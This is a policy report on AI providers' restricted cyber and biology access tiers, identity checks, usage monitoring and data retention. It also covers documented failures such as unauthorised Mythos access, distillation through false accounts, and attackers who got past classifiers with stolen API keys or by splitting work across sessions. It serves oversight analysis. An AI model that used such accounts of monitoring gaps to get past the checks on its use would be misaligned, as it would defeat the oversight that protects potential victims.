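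GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. An organisation needs Red, a separate approval for the model and a security set-up that OpenAI has verified. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to any part of Daybreak.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
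| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploits, offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations | None stated |

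### Biology and chemistry

The cyber tiers relax only cyber safeguards. A penetration tester with Anthropic's highest level of cyber access is still subject to the same biology classifiers as everyone else.

For years Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it began to send most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It worried that well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and that models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

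These safeguards were very broad, and Anthropic has since narrowed them. By the release of Fable 5.1, they were firing 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, such as how a vaccine works. But in August Anthropic wrote that Fable models would "continue to block professional biology and drug development queries", and Fable 5.1 still sent life-science research, such as vaccine design, to Opus, a weaker model.

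Scientists who need more can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos with some safeguards adapted for professional research and the rest unchanged. A biologist and a penetration tester may therefore both have Mythos, but neither can use it for the other's work.

Anthropic developed the programme in partnership with the US government and enrolled the first participants with its help. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit others. Officials clearly have some influence over who gets in, but Anthropic has not described a government review of each applicant like the one for Specialized Access. Its September announcement gave no user limits or list of permitted experiments, so outsiders know much less about what this programme allows than about what the cyber tiers allow.

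OpenAI announced a special access programme for the life sciences when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Vetted customers working in areas such as biodefence could apply for a less restricted version of the model.

### A separate model or relaxed safeguards

Anthropic's approach lets approved customers use a new model as soon as the company is ready to relax its safeguards, and the company doesn't have to train a second model. The public also gets nearly all of the model's ability in other fields. But the product everyone can buy still has the dangerous abilities. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that "the capabilities are in the model and the protections are layered on top", and called such protections speed bumps. If someone gets past Fable's classifiers, the main obstacle left during the conversation is the model's own training to refuse some requests.

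OpenAI has separate cyber models, so the public version can be more reluctant to help with cyber requests. The 2.0% result for Blue shows that GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of the advanced requests after OpenAI had removed the outer checks. Those were plain requests, though, and the model might do worse against someone trying to trick it.

A specialised model isn't necessarily much better at hacking. GPT-5.6 Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploit test, Sol did better within the standard step limit. Much of the benefit to Red customers is therefore that the model refuses less of this work, and a determined attacker would look for ways to stop the ordinary model from refusing it too. Training a specialised model also takes time.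 The latest cyber model is a version of GPT-6, while the general-purpose models have reached GPT-6.2.

### Individuals or organisations

Both companies exclude individuals from their higher tiers, although OpenAI has made exceptions for a few to use Red. An organisation can manage its employees' devices, check their backgrounds and name someone responsible for each test. It also has more to lose from a ban than a person who could try again under another name.

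The rule works against independent researchers, who find many of the flaws that companies later fix. A bug bounty hunter with Defense Access can confirm a flaw is real but needs Red Team Access to develop a full exploit, and a company may pay more for a report that proves how much damage the flaw could do. Anthropic does let a small firm with no recognised accreditation or public record of finding flaws qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work.

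### Internal use or service to customers

Neither company lets an approved customer simply pass its access on. For the test of the bank's login page, Anthropic would expect the security firm to apply rather than the bank, because the firm would be using the model. The firm would need Red Team Access for its own work and then a second approval to serve clients. Its staff could use Claude to attack the login page, but the bank would receive only a finished report that the firm's staff had reviewed. The bank's employees could not type prompts or see the model's raw answers.

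Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that use the model in the background, provided the customer can't direct it. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal use and sends companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. An approved user may test somebody else's system with the owner's explicit permission, but may not resell access or build it into a product.

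Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a security alert or a suggested patch has far less opportunity to do that. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through Claude Security, without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Claude Security returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix.

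This could help far more defenders than the tiers do, since a hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to have a red team. But a list of unfixed flaws in a bank's software would also help a thief who had stolen the code, so the product's safety depends on how well Anthropic can ensure that customers scan only code they own.

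## Checking who the user is

Most Claude users never have to prove who they are. In April 2026 Anthropic said it asked for identification in only a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). People who want the relaxed safeguards of the cyber tiers, however, have to pass a series of checks.

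### Identity document and live photograph

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical original, not a scan or a digital licence. The applicant may also have to take a live selfie. According to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*, the selfie is meant to confirm that the person presenting the document is its holder, which makes a stolen passport much less useful.

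Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside company, Persona, to check applicants' identities. A weakness in Persona's checks could therefore let the same impostor into both programmes. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

If the check works, it ties the account to a real, named person. The police then have somewhere to start if that person commits a crime, and someone the company has banned can't easily return under a new name. But the check doesn't show what the person intends to do, so a thief with a genuine passport passes as easily as a penetration tester hired by a bank.

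### Business registration

An organisation gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf shows their own identity document. For OpenAI, Persona emails the contact named on the application and asks for details of the business. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says OpenAI then checks for itself whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, but doesn't explain what would make one unsuitable.

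A registration number shows only that an organisation legally exists, which is easy to arrange. In the UK, for example, anyone can register a company online, usually within a day. Anthropic requires small testing firms without recognised credentials to be at least a year old, which excludes newly created shell companies but not those that a criminal set up a year in advance.

### Evidence of professional work

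Anthropic asks applicants for Defense Access, its lowest cyber tier, only to describe their security work, and aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires evidence, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks.

An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, which can be a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident response teams, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company's in-house team must provide more, including its leader's name and proof of a security programme (such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year). It also needs either certified testers, published work or a redacted report of a past test.

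Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Redacted reports are harder to check, because the applicant may have blacked out the details that would prove the report is genuine. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but the application doesn't ask for copies of those approvals.

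Checking a user's professional record does the most to distinguish security testers from attackers, because a record takes years to build and its owner has a lot to lose. But it can't rule out a dishonest professional. In December 2025, two Americans with the kind of cybersecurity experience that an access programme looks for pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks on US companies. One had worked at a security firm, managing responses to break-ins, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims.

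### Security controls that the applicant promises

Even an honest firm can let a thief in if its own security is poor. Anthropic therefore asks organisations to attest to certain controls, meaning that they formally declare the controls are in place. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, besides the password, and the replacement of API keys (the secret codes that let software use the API) at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that:

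- its sign-in method resists phishing, in which a fake page captures a user's login details;
- its staff use company accounts on devices the organisation controls;
- it restricts outgoing network traffic;
- it carries out background checks.

Specialized Access adds malware protection on those devices and single sign-on, in which staff reach the service through one login that their employer manages.

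Anthropic can't see from the outside whether a firm has checked its employees' backgrounds, and Anthropic's instructions don't mention inspections. It can withdraw access from a firm that breaks its policies, but it would first have to find out that the firm's declaration was false. OpenAI has relied on attestation too. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026) required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on stricter account settings, but allowed organisations to attest instead that their sign-in resisted phishing.

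### Keeping access with the approved person

The provider's systems enforce some protections without relying on the applicant's word. The strictest for individuals is OpenAI's requirement that every individual member of Daybreak Blue have a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. The key stores a secret that nobody can copy off it, and it checks that the login page is genuine before responding. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard for these keys, says this makes compromised accounts harder and more expensive to resell.

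During registration, OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information the key sends, and rejects models that don't qualify. Applicants have to complete this set-up before they can start the identity check. A user who later turns off the stricter account settings can lose access and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to get a key, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

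A hardware key shows that whoever signs in has the device. It can't stop an approved user from lending the device to a friend or typing in a friend's requests.

Companies often connect software to a model, and software can't tap a security key. Anthropic's control panel for API customers enforces the seven-day limit for Defense Access, so a stolen API key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026 the tier will stop accepting API keys, and Anthropic recommends having the customer's software prove its identity to get a short-lived credential instead. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief with a stolen credential would also need to get into the customer's network to use it.

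| Check | How the provider confirms it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | Persona examines them | The applicant is a real, named person |
| Business registration | Checks on the details supplied | The organisation legally exists |
| Accreditation or credit for finding a flaw | A public registry | The firm has a professional record |
| Redacted test report | Review of an edited document | The team has probably done this work before |
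| Background checks and company devices | The applicant's declaration | The organisation has promised to have these controls |
| Hardware key | Signed information from the key | The person signing in has the registered device |
| Expiry of API keys | A setting in Anthropic's control panel | A stolen key will soon stop working |
| Approved network addresses | The origin of each API request | The request came through the customer's network |

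### Colleagues of the approved applicant

When a provider approves an organisation, it largely lets that organisation choose the users. According to its instructions, Anthropic asks for an identity document from the person who applies, but not from every colleague who later gets access. In the higher tiers, an administrator can add people from the approved team without applying again. OpenAI also lets a customer's administrators decide which employees may use Daybreak.

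On Anthropic's Team plan, which is for smaller organisations, Defense Access applies to every user. If a 20-person company gets approval for its two security specialists, its accountant also gets the relaxed safeguards. Larger customers can restrict access to particular roles or projects, and both providers advise them to do so.

Even careful employers will sometimes choose the wrong person. If one security professional in 1,000 would misuse the access, a team that filled all 75 seats in Red Team Access would have about a 7% chance of including at least one, and 100 such teams would include seven or eight on average. The employer's background checks might lower the risk, but Anthropic has only the employer's word that it did them.

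### Access through cloud platforms and other companies' products

Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must apply to Anthropic for relaxed safeguards and run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it. Customers of some other companies' platforms that offer Claude follow a link to Anthropic's own verification site. OpenAI likewise requires its own approval for Daybreak on Amazon's platform. The developer therefore knows which organisation it has approved, although an administrator's command doesn't reveal who will type the requests.

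Developers know much less about people who use products built on the public models. If a company builds a tutoring app on an API, thousands of students' requests may arrive under that company's account. The app maker might know each student only by an email address, and the developer might not have even that. The public safeguards apply to these users, so they gain no special capability. But if one of them tries to misuse the model, the developer may need the app maker's help to find and ban that person.

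A more serious problem would be an approved customer that secretly shared its relaxed access with outsiders. Anthropic already forbids users to share logins or API keys, and it can remove a customer from the cyber programme for serving clients without permission. For services it approves, it requires the name of a company officer who takes responsibility. But if a customer forwarded an outsider's requests, they would arrive with the right credentials, and the checks made at the application stage would not reveal the outsider.

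OpenAI has tightened its rules on resale. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes new limits in early November on how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. It adds that usage policies due to take effect on 20 November require approval for intermediaries that provide access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would then know who the intermediaries are, but not necessarily who their customers are.

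### The fault in Daybreak Blue's verification

OpenAI's verification process went wrong in August 2026. The company writes on its help page that it fixed "a technical issue" in how it verified users and withdrew Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts involved. It calls this "our error".

The page gives no date, but several users wrote on OpenAI's community forum that they lost access on 19 August. In one thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the fault affected "a limited set of users". OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users were affected.

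It also hasn't said whether the fault let in people who should have failed verification. It asked users to verify again, which suggests that it could no longer rely on their earlier approvals, but it may only have lost the records of valid ones. If the wrong people did get in, some may have had relaxed safeguards for weeks, since one user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported having had access for more than a month.

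Several people reported that they then failed the new check and that support staff could not restore their old approval. The posts don't show whether those people were eligible, so either the first check wrongly approved them or the second wrongly rejected them. The problem affected at least the lower tier, which adds very little attacking ability.

### What a stricter check costs

If a provider makes its checks stricter, it will turn away more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them have bad intent. The figures below are invented because neither company publishes its error rates.

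| | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad applicants it stops | 90% | 98% |
| Share of honest applicants it rejects | 5% | 15% |
| Bad applicants admitted | 10 | 2 |
| Honest applicants turned away | 495 | 1,485 |

The stricter check keeps out eight more bad applicants and turns away 990 more honest ones, or about 124 for each extra bad applicant it stops. Even with the looser check, about 85% of the people turned away are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber bad ones.

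Whether that is a good trade depends on what the tier unlocks. It would be a poor trade for a tier that mainly helps people analyse malware, but it could be worthwhile for one that might let a single bad user shut down a power grid. This is a reason to ask for more evidence in the higher tiers, as both companies do.

Repeat applications make the looser check weaker than it appears. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. If all 90 rejected bad applicants reapplied and the check stopped the same share of them, another nine would get in, for a total of 19. A reviewer who compares the new application with the old one should stop more of them.

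### How banks check their customers

The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require US banks to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and to verify the customer's identity. Banks must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. A bank that neglects these duties risks fines and prosecution. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to crimes involving its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Those failures had lasted for years, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee good checks, though banks can face large penalties for bad ones.

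No US law in force appears to require AI companies to verify their users in this way. The EU's AI Act doesn't expressly require it either, but China does for some AI services. The frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A US Senate committee has approved a bill on chatbots, the GUARD Act, but the checks it would require concern users' ages.

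Cloud providers came closer to a legal duty to check users in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal also covered their foreign resellers, and one of its aims was to stop foreign attackers from training large AI models on American computers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not yet enacted. Even if Commerce finalised the rule, providers would not have to check American customers, and the rule is aimed at people who rent computers rather than people who query a finished model.

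The US government has already imposed some customer checks on sales of advanced chips, case by case, as conditions of export licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). These checks cover who gets the hardware, so they do little to identify someone using Claude or ChatGPT.

An AI company that skips its own identity checks is therefore mostly breaking its own policy rather than the law. If its published safety framework promised the checks, however, California could seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, compared with the roughly $3 billion that TD Bank paid.

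## Watching what approved and ordinary users do

A provider has to monitor what approved users do with its models, because an identity check can't detect a tester who later starts attacking companies without their permission. The provider also has to monitor ordinary users, most of whom have never verified their identity.

### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers that check each request and answer. They can stop a request for ransomware, but some misuse looks harmless when each message is checked separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks in April 2026, those personas talked to at least 25,000 users of a service advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude read like ordinary role play,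 and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

Providers therefore also look for patterns across many requests and accounts. One question about a company's network probably comes from an engineer, but the same question about thirty companies in a week is more worrying. Anthropic also uses metadata (facts about an account other than what its user typed) to find groups of linked fake accounts.

If the automated systems flag something serious, people investigate. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that includes specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence. Investigators try to find out who is behind the activity and which other accounts they hold, because banning one account does little to stop someone who has many.

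Anthropic has milder options than a ban. It can demand identification from accounts it suspects of reselling Claude or operating from China, Russia or Iran, which also alerts the user that they are under suspicion. If the user fails the check, Anthropic bans the account. It can also narrow or withdraw the access of Cyber Verification Program members at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

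After a ban, the company may tell the victims, other AI companies or the authorities. In the dating case, Anthropic also gave Apple and Google details of the apps. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and frontier developers have incident-reporting duties. Otherwise, the company seems largely free to decide whether to call the police.

### What a provider can and cannot see

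An AI company sometimes sees a crime before anyone else does. For example, Anthropic may see someone choosing the audience and drafting the posts for a propaganda campaign, which a social network usually discovers once the posts are circulating. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* argues that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models.

Anthropic can see only what happens within its own product. Once a propaganda campaign is live, the company has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened. It also can't see what its users do with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating studio used one company's model for its personas and others for suggested replies and pictures. A Chinese defence researcher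 used Claude to build software for selecting military targets and also connected that software to a model on a private network, where no provider could monitor it.

Even on its own service, a provider may misidentify a user, because requests made with a stolen API key appear to come from the company that owns the key. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The seven-day limit for Defense Access would have ended this sooner, although the attackers might have stolen the next key too.

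### Why Anthropic began keeping business customers' data

A provider needs a record of past requests to look for patterns. Many businesses had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. A bank or law firm may need this because strict rules govern who can see its clients' information. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare that request with earlier ones.

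When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it decided that these checks were not enough for such capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of customers who had zero data retention or used a cloud platform. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

Anthropic employees can read a business customer's conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations in software that prevents copying, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep it.

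Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode their existing agreements and that they could not opt out. A company that insisted on zero data retention had to use a weaker model.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It entered public beta in late November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The system has four steps:

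1. The customer's prompts and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert, called a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or answers.
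4. The customer's own security staff investigate.

Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company reads the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the checks itself. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer that wants to appeal can share the conversation.

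| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What the automated checks can compare | Who investigates an alert | Whether the provider's staff can read the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or in the cloud platform | Many requests over time | Anthropic | Yes, if flagged for serious harm or at the customer's request |
| Ordinary zero data retention | Not stored by the provider | Nothing beyond the current request | The provider, with little to go on | No, except for suspected child abuse images |
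| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud storage | Many requests over time | The customer | No |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's key | Many requests over time | The customer, while OpenAI sees category and severity | Only if the customer shares it, except for suspected child abuse images |

Leaving the investigation to the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its API key or if an employee is using Claude to plan a theft, and it can question the employee. This approach works badly when the organisation is the offender, because the alert goes to the people breaking the rules. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert. OpenAI's design deals with this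 better, since OpenAI can still close an account without reading its content.

Both designs may also be less effective against an attacker who uses keys stolen from several customers, because each customer would have only part of the evidence. In their announcements, neither company says whether its system can combine alerts from different customers.

There is a larger gap until the new system is ready, because some of the users with the fewest restrictions are also among those Anthropic can monitor least. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready for them. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention, but as of October an organisation with this exemption could join for internal work without retention. If that organisation has Red Team Access, its staff can do attack work that the public safeguards would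 block, and Anthropic keeps no record to examine afterwards. The exempt organisations are probably mostly large, regulated companies with their own security teams, which reduces the risk.

### Three operations that Anthropic found

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group disguised the purpose of its work and used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions for each attack.

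Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its announcement doesn't say how long the group had been active before it was noticed. Some of the break-ins succeeded, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

The second case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, investigators looked further because the work was to be done at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't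 offer it. The platform used zero data retention to hide the scientists' questions.

Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and told governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and Claude was helping to edit the results of the same research. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but the case shows that a ban is only a minor setback for someone who can open another account without showing identification.

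In the third case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist tried 42 targets, broke into at least 14 and published a searchable database of people linked to a political movement. The campaign relied entirely on stolen API keys and ran for a month before Anthropic disrupted it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it detected the campaign.

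A month is a long time compared with how long these attacks take. In one break-in, ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In 2025, a group using Claude Code extorted at least 17 organisations within a month, according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. An investigation that takes days can protect later victims, but the current victim has to rely on safeguards that work in real time.

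### The latest reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian campaign used invented journalists. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns. But the recruited researchers had written much of the centre's published work, so losing ChatGPT would not necessarily stop the centre.

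AI companies open some investigations because of evidence from outside their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated posts on social media. Anthropic did not find a Russian operation that produced daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic until it received a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. The material was already on the air, so the operation had got past Anthropic's monitoring.

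Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. This is useful because a report on one provider's models can miss most of an operation that uses several.

### What the threat reports can show

The reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that companies catch some of it, but poor evidence of how much they miss. Suppose a company catches 50 operations in a year. If its monitoring finds 90% of all operations, it has missed five or six. If it finds 10%, it has missed 450. The published report could look the same in both cases, and none of these reports gives a rate of missed cases. An increase in caught operations from one year to the next could come from more misuse or better detection.

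The companies also choose which cases to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the September report Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse so far, but Anthropic chose the cases it considered "most notable and novel". The report's biology chapter concludes that providers need to verify users and retain data, which Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic both gathered the evidence for this policy and benefits from it, though the conclusion may still be right.

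Outsiders can check a few of the claims. Microsoft independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July, and Anthropic publishes technical traces that other companies can look for in their own records. But outsiders can't check most of the figures. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had said the spies' AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

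The reports are more credible because they include failures that a company interested only in advertising its safeguards would have left out. Anthropic admits that the banned virus platform returned within days. It also says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but did less well when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, which could mean that the stronger safeguards work. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu, for example, ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the better ones blocked the work. But Fable came out less than three months before the end of the nine-month period the report covers, and was then offline for almost three weeks. Offenders skilled enough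 to misuse Fable may also be the hardest to detect.

The strongest argument for this kind of monitoring is that providers can't do it when people download a model and run it themselves. If the spies of 2025 had run a model on their own computers, no AI company would have noticed them, closed their accounts or warned their targets. Hosting doesn't give a provider lasting control, though. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude. The comparison with downloadable models is a good reason to keep dangerous capabilities on hosted ones, but it doesn't show what share of offenders the monitoring catches.

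### Whether anyone audits the monitoring

No authority appears to audit this monitoring regularly. The European Commission comes closest. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they monitor the use of their models and is still assessing their replies. California can penalise a company that breaks a published promise about monitoring, but it doesn't require an independent audit that would reveal the breach. The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, but that review doesn't cover what users do after they are admitted.

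Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers keep logs of access to their data, so they can check whether Anthropic respects their privacy. They can't use the logs to find out how often Anthropic fails to detect misuse by others. Forrester observes that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards "without any real public governance structure".

An auditor could estimate the missing figure by opening test accounts that imitate known offenders, without warning the provider's investigators, and recording how many the provider finds and how quickly. Some of the accounts should have zero data retention, because the provider has the least evidence about how those accounts are used.

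## When restricted access and safeguards have failed

Outsiders can't measure how much misuse AI companies miss, but several failures have become public. A small group gained access to a restricted model through one of Anthropic's contractors, Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to copy the abilities of public models, and testers got past some of the safeguards on Fable 5.

### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

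On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few people in a private online forum gained access to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, based on documents and an unnamed source. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says that the forum's members collect information about unreleased AI models and that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

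The group got in through a contractor's systems, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The group used the model regularly but reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The incident therefore caused no known damage, but only because of how the group chose to use the model. A criminal with the same access would have had two weeks to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of the access, which suggests but doesn't prove that its own monitoring had not found the group first.

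David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Even if only 2,000 people had access and one in 1,000 was willing to share it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also said China must already have got into the model, but offered no evidence except how easily the forum had got in.

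### False accounts and distillation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities, mainly coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

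AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But Anthropic doesn't allow customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and it doesn't sell Claude in China. LawAI, a research institute, also distinguishes ordinary distillation from what the companies in this case allegedly did.

Individual requests looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed hundreds of accounts sending similar ones, tens of thousands of times, about the same narrow skills. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

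Anthropic responded with new detection tools and shared technical evidence with other AI companies. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes it said people most often exploited to set up false accounts. Security research programmes give trusted people better access, so they are an obvious target for anyone who can pass as a researcher.

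These measures did not prevent a larger campaign. According to Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, in a letter to two senators. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, about as many as the three earlier campaigns combined, but averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, up from roughly 700 in the earlier ones. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The campaign might have been larger without the new defences, but they didn't make copying on this scale impractical.

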